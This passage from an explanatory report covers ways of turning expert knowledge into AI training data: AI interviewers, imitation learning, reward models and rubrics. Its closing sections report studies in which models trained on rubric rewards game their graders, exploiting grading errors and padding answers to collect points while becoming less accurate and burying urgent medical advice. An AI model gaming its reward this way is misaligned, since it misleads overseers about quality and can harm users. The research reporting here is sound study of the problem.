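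Li, Tamkin and colleagues called their version generative active task elicitation in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In different variants, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants instead described their preferences in writing or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants.

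Afterwards, each person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to predict their answers. If it gave an 80 per cent chance that someone would accept an address, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The interviews scored higher than people's own written descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than the descriptions on all three topics, though the advantage on the bread question could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing a description. The study tested personal preferences, though, not skills that take years to learn.

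The AI company Anthropic has run interviews on a much larger scale, with its language model Claude as the interviewer. Claude drafts an interview plan for researchers to edit, talks with each person for 10 to 15 minutes and then helps analyse the transcripts (Anthropic, 2025). In the first test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals about their use of AI. About 97 per cent of them rated the interview at least 5 out of 7 for how well it captured their thoughts.

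That rating measures whether people recognised themselves in the conversation, not whether their account was accurate. In the interviews, 65 per cent said AI mainly helped them with tasks at work rather than doing tasks for them. When Anthropic analysed how people actually used Claude, only 47 per cent of tasks fitted that description. The two samples contained different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported. One microbiologist described a procedure in which the next step depended on the exact colour of the cells, but said the differences "have to be seen to be understood", so the interview identified this tacit knowledge without capturing it.

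For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude asked 80,508 people a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Many began by talking about productivity. When Claude asked what they hoped this would make possible, some said they wanted to automate their emails to spend more time with their families. The transcript can't show whether they had wanted that from the start or thought of it because Claude asked for a deeper reason.

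There is less evidence on how AI interviewers compare with human ones. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with a person or a small language model. The model asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65 per cent more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a gap of three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They also had to discard the model's first day of interviews, in which it repeated questions and once produced long passages on an unrelated subject.

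The human interviewers in that study were trained but not expert, and the topic, how students ask for help, was easier to draw out than tacit knowledge. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), a paper on finding out what software users need, reports that in free-form chats, language models often miss requirements that people don't state and tend to ask generic questions early on. A model that follows the steps of the critical decision method might do better than one given only a topic and a time limit.

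### Turning answers into training data

The simplest way to use an interview is to turn it into instructions in the model's prompt, as Cho and colleagues did. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a related system for the energy sector that stores material from interviews and think-aloud sessions for a model to look up when needed. Neither approach changes the model itself.

Interviews can also capture the reasoning behind an expert's replies, so that a model can be trained on both. Each record in Wang and colleagues' data contains the conversation, the novice's reply, the expert's three decisions and the expert's reply. A developer can use supervised fine-tuning to train a model to write the decisions before the reply. For the fractions mistake, the target text might be "the child has added the tops and the bottoms; ask a question; help the child see that the total is too small", followed by the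 tutor's question about a half.

Hard incidents make good test cases. The developer gives the model the boy's four wrong sums and the story up to just before the tutor covered the page, then checks what the model does next. These cases have to stay out of the training data, or the model may reproduce a memorized answer. The tutor's remarks about what a novice would get wrong can also go into a rubric.

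Worked reasoning carries the most risk, because training teaches the model to reproduce the recorded reason whether or not it is true. Suppose the tutor asked about a half out of habit. When the interviewer wanted a reason, the tutor made up the explanation that the total was too small. The model would learn to give that explanation too, and readers would think it showed how the model had decided.

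Developers can make this worse by asking a language model to fill in reasons the expert never gave, because a model can write a plausible justification for almost any reply. Developers can check for this by giving the model the tutor's reply to a different child and seeing whether it produces an equally convincing explanation. If it does, its explanations are not evidence of how the tutor thinks.

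### Catching an invented explanation

An invented explanation is harder to spot than an omission. If the tutor says "I don't know, I just asked", the interviewer knows to probe further, but a fluent answer gives them no reason to. The tutor may not be lying, since people can respond to a cue without being able to identify it, as in the syllable experiment that Polanyi described.

In Li and colleagues' email task, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu", which the written rule would have excluded. GPT-4's predictions on that task were slightly worse when it had people's written descriptions than when it had no information, though the difference may have been noise.

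A developer can test an expert's explanation by using it to predict what the expert will do in new cases. Suppose the tutor says, "I ask a question unless the child is upset." The developer shows the tutor 20 new mistakes, and for each one the tutor chooses whether to ask a question, work through the sum or move on. A colleague who knows only the tutor's rule tries to predict her choices.

The colleague's score should be compared with two others. If the tutor asks a question in 12 of the 20 cases, always guessing "question" would get 12 right. If she sees the same cases a month later and makes the same choice in 16 of them, a rule can't be expected to do much better than 16. A colleague who gets 12 right has learned nothing from her explanation beyond her most common response, while one who gets 14 right is halfway between that baseline and the tutor's own consistency.

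Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of this kind in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to predict the person's answers to survey questions. Its predictions were right 69.4 per cent of the time, halfway between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer (59.3 per cent) and the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later (79.5 per cent). Predictions based only on age, sex and other demographic details were right 60.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing the most common answer.

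The participants also played games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. Interviews and survey answers together predicted these choices no better than demographic details did, although what people said about themselves helped to predict their other answers. A developer who wants to capture what the tutor does should therefore test the tutor's explanation against her actual replies to children rather than her answers to more questions about teaching.

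An explanation that predicts well may still be wrong if two cues usually occur together. If children mostly get upset towards the end of a lesson, the tutor may be responding to the time instead. To find out, the developer needs to see what she does when a child is calm and two minutes are left.

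## Recording people at work and learning from demonstrations

A developer who doubts the tutor's explanation can record the tutor's lessons and train a model on these demonstrations. The model can learn to copy her actions directly, or to infer what she was trying to achieve and find its own way of achieving it.

### Predicting the expert's next action

In behavioural cloning, the developer splits the recording into pairs, each containing a situation and the expert's next action, and trains a model to predict the action from the situation. The trained model, called a policy, predicts what the expert would do, does it, and repeats the process in the new situation. Supervised fine-tuning on the tutor's replies is behavioural cloning in which the actions are tokens.

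A policy trained on demonstrations can fail because its own actions determine which situation comes next. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cloned a person's steering in a racing game whose track floats in space. Adding more laps to the training data didn't stop the kart falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained little about how to recover from a mistake. They also cloned a planning program that was expert at Super Mario Bros., and Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The program had always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle.

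Ross and colleagues give a formula for how bad this can get. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice at a rate of ε in the situations the expert gets into. Over T steps:

worst-case extra cost = ε × T²

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the formula gives a worst-case average of 0.001 × 100² = 10 spoiled steps. The chance of making any error in 100 steps is just under 10 per cent, but a single error may ruin everything that follows. The formula is a little pessimistic here, because an error that spoils all the remaining steps will come about halfway through on average, so the average number of spoiled steps is nearer 5. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst case.

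The cost is much lower if the policy also acts well in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, and if those mistakes are quickly recoverable:

worst-case extra cost = u × ε × T

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost is at most 1 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. But if a mistake can't be undone, as when a surgeon cuts an artery, u may be as high as 100, and the worst case is 10 again.

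### Letting the expert correct the learner

To train a policy on its own mistakes, Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
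4. The developer adds the labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in tests.

For the tutor, step 3 means reading lessons the model gave and writing what she would have said at each turn. Many of the situations would be new to her, because she wouldn't have confused the child in the first place.

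In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled situations. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

Later theory makes cloning look better in some settings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one policy covers every step, the worst-case gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Asking the expert for corrections can't improve on that without further assumptions. However, the main proof assumes that the model could in principle match the expert exactly, which is impossible if, for example, the model receives only the text of a lesson while the tutor reacts to the child's face.

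Physical movement is harder to clone than text because a predicted joint angle is nearly always slightly off, while a predicted token can match the expert's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for simple, smooth policies these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down by itself after a disturbance. Predicting several moves at once helps, as do more varied demonstrations. In systems that don't settle down, no method that only observes the expert can avoid the problem in general.

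Robot developers often use a version of DAgger in which an operator watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combined such corrections with reinforcement learning to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. In each round of box assembly, the robot made 600 attempts alone and 360 with operator interventions. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second model learned to predict how many steps remained until success. The system used those predictions to label each action as good or bad, except that it counted every human correction as good. It then trained the robot's policy on all the actions and their labels.

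The final policy completed more than twice as many espressos and mixed laundry items per hour as a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, and it failed about half as often. The corrections don't account for all of this improvement. When the robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without any corrections, they still completed about 50 per cent more per hour. Amin and colleagues note that taking over from the robot disrupts the task and that even expert operators do it inconsistently. Corrections help with large mistakes, but less with subtler faults such as slowness.

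### Inferring the goal from the behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a score, called a reward, that would make that behaviour the best choice. A model trained on a reward that matched the tutor's real goal might act well in situations that no recording covers.

Unfortunately, many goals fit the same behaviour. Suppose the tutor can respond to a mistake in three ways.

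| Reply | Does the child find the mistake? | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | Yes | 3 |
| Work through the sum | No | 2 |
| Give the answer | No | 1 |

The tutor asks a question every time. If the reward is one point when the child finds the mistake, the three replies earn 1, 0 and 0, so asking is best. If the reward is one point per minute, they earn 3, 2 and 1, so asking is still best. The recordings are therefore equally consistent with a tutor who wants the child to think and one who is paid by the minute and wants to prolong the lesson.

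*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two further reasons for the ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which reply is best. And a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all replies equally good.

To tell the first two goals apart, the developer could record the tutor with a quicker child, who would answer the question in one minute, while working through the sum would still take two. A tutor who wants the child to find the mistake will still ask the question, but one who wants to fill time will work through the sum. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes mathematically how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data, and how combining several tasks can reduce it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement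 Learning* (2024) points out that it is enough to find a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, so some ambiguity can remain. For example, the developer needn't know whether finding the mistake is worth one point or ten, because the best behaviour is the same.

The strength of a preference matters more when goals conflict, and an expert's inconsistency can help measure it. Under the preference formula for reward models, a tutor who picks the question over the worked sum 73 per cent of the time values it one point more, and 88 per cent means two points more. This method can rule out a reward of zero for everything, which would predict a fifty-fifty split. But the formula assumes that people waver because the options are close in value, and a tired tutor with a strong preference could pick the question as often as an alert tutor with a weaker one.

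In longer tasks, the program also has to add up the rewards that each action leads to later. The tutor may accept ten slow, confusing minutes today because they save an hour next month, but a recording of one lesson won't show the time saved.

### Driving robots by remote control

In teleoperation, a person drives a robot with equipment such as hand controllers and a headset while the system records the robot's camera images and movements. These recordings give a model the kind of data it needs to control the same robot. Collections of them can be very large. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, draws on more than 200,000 hours of recordings across more than 20,000 tasks.

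Someone who is good at a task may be bad at doing it through a robot. Six of the team's operators started at about 180 to 400 successful items an hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. Poor equipment can also cause awkward movements. If the video lags, an operator overshoots, waits and corrects, and all of this goes into the training data as if it were part of the skill.

The team tested how much of this a robot would copy. They trained four policies to move a block, each on 100 demonstrations, and varied the share that contained pauses and detours. When 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained them, the robot reproduced about 90 per cent of the extra distance and took 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3. It reproduced only about 45 per cent of the added jerkiness. The robot could still complete the task, so a developer who checked only for success would have missed the problem.

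### Filming manual work from the worker's viewpoint

People can wear a camera and do the job with their own hands instead of controlling a robot. Software then estimates their hand movements from the video and converts them into movements a robot could make.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a model on 20,854 hours of this video, mostly from homes, factories, shops and other everyday settings. They then connected human movements to the robot's using about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of teleoperated robots doing matched tasks. Finally, they trained the model on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, such as sorting cards or transferring liquid with a syringe. This improved average success by 54 per cent over a model without the earlier training. In a separate comparison, the robot's performance rose steadily as the researchers increased the video from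 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

Other projects have found the same pattern. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human recordings in steps from zero to 7,831 hours, and success on four tasks rose at every step. The gains may require a lot of video, though. According to *ZEGO* (2026), the Dyna-2 project went from 1,000 hours of video to one million, and average performance on 14 robot tasks rose from 20 to 53 per cent.

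Hours are an incomplete measure of a dataset, because a thousand hours of one person would teach a model that person's habits. *EgoVerse* (2026) collected 1,362 hours from 2,087 people doing 1,965 tasks. Policies generally improved with more human data, but the benefit depended on how well the data matched what the robot had to do.

When the match is good, even a small amount of video can train an effective policy. *HumanEgo* (2026) compared ways to use 30 minutes of recording time. A policy trained only on teleoperation succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Replacing a quarter of the teleoperation with first-person video raised this to 72.5 per cent, and using only video raised it to 95 per cent. The people in the videos moved more smoothly than the teleoperated robot and rarely paused.

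It is less clear whether these models learn the finest manual skills. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that more first-person video improved predictions of wrist movements more than predictions of finger movements. This matters for work such as sewing, where the tacit knowledge is probably mostly in how the fingers move.

Workers may not know what the cameras are for. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a packer in an Indian textile factory learned the cameras' purpose from the reporter.

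### Logging office work

A computer can record office work with no extra equipment. For *CUA-Suite* (2026), people completed more than 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications while software recorded the screen and logged every click, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond. Experts based the tasks on what they would do at work. But the recordings total about 55 hours, or about 20 seconds per task, which is enough time to crop a photograph but too short for judgements such as whether a set of accounts looks suspicious.

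Existing videos offer longer recordings. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) collected 55,603 screen recordings, mostly tutorials, totalling about 10,000 hours. Ordinary video has no log of clicks, so software has to infer the actions from the images. Tutorial presenters also usually know in advance what will work, and they may have cut out the hesitations and dead ends that show judgement most clearly.

Recording people's normal activity avoids this. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) used screenshots taken over 28 days on 20 people's phones, covering 1,837 hours of use. Software turned them into 360,000 descriptions of events, though these didn't always match human labels. Unlike the CUA-Suite recordings, the screenshots don't come with a stated task, so a model has to infer why someone opened a message and then closed it again.

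Meta tried to collect this kind of data from its own employees in 2026. It planned to log their keystrokes and mouse clicks because its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). By September it had suspended the programme after workers protested and a leak exposed the data inside the company, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

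### What the recording leaves out

An expert may act on something that the recording doesn't contain. The Maniformer team showed this with a block outside the view of a robot's camera. The operator had to pick it up with the nearer of the robot's two hands. The team trained policies on three kinds of demonstration and tested each policy 30 times.

| What the operator did | Chose the correct hand | Moved the block successfully |
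|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Had only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Leaned the robot over to look, then reached | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases the operators chose correctly, but the policies chose no better than chance, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In the third case the recording showed the block before the operator chose a hand, so the policy could learn to look and to use what it found. Limiting operators to the robot's cameras wasn't enough, because they could still act on what they remembered.

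The developer could run the same test on the tutor by having her teach through a text chat. If she still caught the child's mistakes, a transcript would probably contain the cues she needed. If her teaching got much worse, the developer should record the child's face and voice too.

Recordings also leave out the options that an expert rejected. A log of an insurance clerk's work shows that she approved a claim, but not that she nearly asked for a second repair estimate. An approval that took little judgement would look identical in the log. The developer could ask her afterwards which other actions she had considered, or look for long pauses and deleted text. Pauses and deletions are only hints, since she may have paused for a reason unrelated to the claim.

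Recordings can also miss rare emergencies. If a dangerous fault occurs in one shift out of 1,000, 500 recorded shifts have a 61 per cent chance of containing no examples of it. Skilled workers make emergencies even rarer by preventing trouble early, much as the Mario expert never got stuck. Developers can stage emergencies in a simulator or reconstruct real ones through interviews.

### When the model copies the wrong cue

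Even if a recording contains the cue that the expert used, a model may rely on something else that merely appears alongside it. *OpenCUA* (2025), which describes a tool for recording computer use, gives a simple example. If a developer pairs each click with a screenshot from the same moment, the mouse pointer may already be over the right button. A model could then predict the clicks almost perfectly by finding the pointer, without learning anything about the task. When the model works alone, nobody will have moved the pointer to the right button beforehand. Developers can avoid this problem by using a screenshot from before the pointer starts to move.

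Other false cues are part of the work itself. Suppose the insurance clerk opens the full policy document only when a claim looks odd, and usually rejects the claim afterwards. A cloned model may learn to reject any claim when the document is open. It could score well on the clerk's recorded cases, because a rejection usually follows when the document is opened.

Corrections can break this link. When the model does the work itself, it will sometimes open the document for an ordinary claim and then start to reject the claim. The clerk steps in and approves it, which creates an example of an open document with nothing wrong, something her own work would rarely have produced. With enough of these examples, the open document stops being a good predictor of rejection, and the model has to find a better one. But if she recognises odd claims from the customer's voice on the phone, and the system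 records only her screen, corrections can't supply the missing cue.

Narration can direct the model to the relevant part of the recording. If the clerk remarks that the repair invoice is dated before the accident, the developer knows which two dates on the screen matter. *EgoStudy* provides some evidence that words help in physical tasks too. Detailed captions for first-person videos improved how well models transferred what they learned to robots. However, captions mostly describe what someone is doing, while the clerk also gives reasons, which need the same checks as an interviewed expert's.

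## Turning judgements into comparisons, ratings and rubrics

Recordings show what the tutor did, but not what she would think of replies she would never write, and a model in training produces thousands of these. The simplest way to get her judgement is to show her two replies and ask which is better.

Choosing is usually easier than stating a standard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, say that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, because their judgements rely on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs. The tutor can choose between two replies just by reacting to them, but to write down a standard she would have to find the cues she uses, name them and say how much each one matters in lessons that haven't happened yet. MYCIN's specialists likewise found making comparisons easier than assigning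 certainty weights.

Choosing between two replies also avoids differences in how harshly people mark, since a harsh marker like Carla can still pick the same reply as Ben. But the tutor has to pick one even if both are terrible. A rating out of 10 would record that they were terrible, provided the tutor uses the scale the same way from day to day.

### From choices to scores

The preference formula that reward models use has a name, the Bradley-Terry model. With d for A's score minus B's, it is:

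P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

When d is 1, a rater should choose A about 73 per cent of the time, so if A is the better reply, about 27 per cent of the labels will be wrong.

Asking more people helps. If five raters judge independently and each is right 73 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time (all five are right 21 per cent of the time, exactly four 38 per cent and exactly three 28 per cent).

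Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose all five raters favour length, and each scores B two points higher because it is longer. Then d falls from 1 to −1, each rater picks A only 27 per cent of the time, and the majority is right about 13 per cent of the time. With fifty more raters like these, the majority would almost always be wrong. A shared preference for replies that agree with the user would have the same effect.

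The developer fits a reward model by adjusting its scores until its predictions match the choices. Suppose ten tutors compare A and B, and seven choose A. If the scores start equal, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of choosing A. Each vote for A exerts an upward push on the gap (A's score minus B's) equal to 1 minus the predicted chance, and each vote for B exerts a downward push equal to the chance itself. The net push is 7 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 2, so A's score rises relative to B's. When the gap reaches about 0.85, the predicted chance is 70 per cent, and the pushes cancel because 7 × 0.3 equals 3 × 0.7.

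A real reward model is usually a language model that reads a reply and outputs a number, instead of storing a separate score for each reply. The tutors' votes on one pair therefore also change the scores of replies they never saw. This makes the reward model useful, but it also means that any false cue it learns, such as brevity, affects the scores of new replies.

### How often raters agree

People don't always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. They chose the same side in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They did so 74 per cent of the time where they had first called one reply much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, people who pick their real favourite 80 per cent of the time would repeat their choice 68 per cent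 of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Experts can disagree even when they take their time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers asked professionals to compare finished pieces of work from their own occupations, such as documents and spreadsheets. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. The study left out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge, where agreement might well be lower.

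Who the developer hires also matters. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other about half the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of these.

When Jha used the labels to rank six language models, both groups' labels produced the same ranking because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. But a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so the choice of raters could still affect it even when the ranking stays the same.

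Clear instructions help up to a point. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI labelling, reports that reward models improved substantially with verified data and clear labelling rules. Some preferences were still ill-defined because people differed over things like tone and how much information they wanted.

### How a reward model settles disagreements

If raters want different things, fitting one score to their choices amounts to holding a vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each reply ranks replies by the average share of comparisons they would win against the others. This voting rule is a version of the Borda count.

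Suppose 100 tutors rank four replies to the fractions mistake, and they fall into two camps.

| Reply | Rank given by 55 tutors | Rank given by 45 tutors | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the effort and leaves the mistake for next time | 1st | 4th | 55% |
| Says "have another look" | 2nd | 2nd | 67% |
| Repeats the original question | 3rd | 3rd | 33% |
| Says bluntly that the answer is wrong | 4th | 1st | 45% |

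"Have another look" gets the highest score, although it is nobody's favourite and 55 tutors prefer the praise. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that the Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

The result also depends on which replies the developer included. Without the reply that repeats the question, praise would come first with 55 per cent, ahead of "have another look" with 50 per cent. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of copies can also change the scores.

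Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which changes the rule again. Praise would then win all three of its comparisons by 55 to 45, and it would make no difference that 45 tutors think it is the worst reply.

None of these rules accounts for how much each person stands to lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits most users slightly, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

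One remedy is for the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which was which. The predicted ranges revealed the conflict, and marking down replies with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops the same idea with a reward model that predicts an average score and a spread.

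### Writing a rubric

Unlike a choice between two replies, a rubric records some of the tutor's reasons, so a language model can use it to grade new replies without her. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no automatic check and add detail where a check exists.

The tutor should start with a batch of good and bad replies rather than a blank page. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people grading a language model's outputs needed criteria to grade, but had to grade some outputs before they could state their criteria. They also wanted to add criteria whenever they saw a new kind of bad output.

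Someone who writes a rubric after reading replies may tailor the criteria to the ones she already likes. To prevent this, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people write criteria from the request alone. A developer can get most of the benefit of seeing replies, and most of the protection against tailoring, by writing the rubric from one batch of replies and testing it on another.

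Next, the expert names the criteria and sets their weights. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) gives experts useful rules for this. Each criterion should cover one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and include everything a grader needs to know. Experts first decide how important or harmful each feature is, then choose a weight from −10 to 10.

The tutor's first draft for the fractions mistake might look like this:

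| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Compares two fifths with a half | +8 |
| Leaves the child something to work out | +5 |
| Acknowledges the child's effort | +2 |
| Gives the correct total | −6 |

The score is the total weight of the criteria a reply meets, divided by the 15 points available. Any total below zero counts as zero.

| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Is two fifths more or less than a half?" | 8 + 5 = 13 | 0.87 |
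| "Good try! Have another look." | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.47 |
| "Good try! The answer is five sixths." | 2 − 6 = −4 | 0 |

The tutor agrees with this order, so she tries the rubric on fresh replies. One of them reads, "Good try! Two fifths is less than a half, so your answer is too small. What should it be?" It gets full marks, but she thinks it is worse than the first reply, because the child should be the one to notice that the total is too small. She changes the first criterion to "gets the child to compare two fifths with a half, without giving the result". The new reply's score drops to 0.47, and the revised rubric needs to be tested on another fresh batch.

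### Rubrics on a large scale

Companies now pay professionals to write rubrics by the thousand. For PRBench, 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria. One criterion deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria.

When independent experts reviewed the *PRBench* rubrics, they agreed with 93.9 per cent of the criteria. Experts agreed less about whether a particular answer met the criteria. Agreement between two experts grading the same answers was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

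Agreement between raters can be much higher. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave the same verdict 99.8 per cent of the time, but the criteria they applied were factual checks, such as whether a calculated value was correct or a required field was present. A developer who keeps only the criteria on which everyone agrees may discard the judgement that the experts were hired to provide.

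### What training on rubrics achieves

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rubrics give a better training signal than plain ratings. GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers. A small language model then wrote 16 replies to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

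The resulting model scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than one trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that grader rewards. That can't explain why rubric training on science questions also improved scores on a multiple-choice test by up to 7 per cent.

The rubrics worked best when GPT-4o-mini read all the criteria and gave one overall score. Adding up the weights worked less well, which suggests that a weighted sum doesn't capture everything that makes an answer good.

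### What a checklist loses

Medical examiners have compared checklists with overall judgements for years. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* looked at 144 exam results and found that the checklist was the least reliable format. Checklist scores correlated at only 0.19 with the examiners' overall ratings of performance, compared with 0.85 for a short scale of nine broader competencies.

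Checklists sometimes do better. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, the checklist and the overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. It used a five-point scale for each item instead of a yes or no, which may have helped. The checklist also showed physicians which part of the scan they needed to improve.

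A weighted checklist is the same kind of formula that Goldberg fitted to the psychologists' ratings, and it also fails to capture skill in judging unusual combinations of cues. A joke might relax one child and humiliate another who is close to tears, but a criterion that gives two points for warmth scores the joke the same in both cases. The tutor could add a criterion for upset children, then another for upset children who like jokes, but there are too many such combinations for her to write a criterion for each.

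Experts may still make an overall judgement even when they have a rubric. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists to rate eight separate factors, but concluded that the psychiatrists were relying on an overall sense of risk rather than distinguishing between the factors.

A total score can also hide which qualities earned the points. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined a 100-point rubric for Korean writing on which AI essays scored about 18 points higher than student essays. Correct spelling and a suitable register accounted for 45 per cent of that gap. The AI essays all got full marks for spelling, so those marks can't be used to tell which of them had the best ideas.

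### How models score well with worse answers

Training makes these gaps more serious, because a model rewarded for meeting criteria will learn the easiest way to meet them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens.

In the first case, the grader makes mistakes and the model learns to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three stronger models check its grading. Early in training, all three rejected 39 per cent of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65 per cent. Often the reply contained only one of two things the criterion asked for, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. When they trained with a better grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

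The second problem is the rubric itself. With the better grader, the three strong models favoured the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

A likely reason is that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model with different weights.

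*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) directly tested a suspected cause, the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had written to test whether the answer was appropriate, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text.

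Cutting the answers by 42 per cent didn't help, so length wasn't the main cause. Grouping the same criteria, and giving an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's points for specific failures such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 for appropriateness. The untrained model still scored much higher, although its cautious answers left out much of what the detailed criteria required.

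The tutor's rubric shows why grouping criteria helps. "Good try! Have another look" scores 0.47 even though it doesn't address the mistake. If the first two criteria earn points only when both are met, this reply's score drops to 0.13 (2 points out of 15), while the question about a half still scores 0.87.

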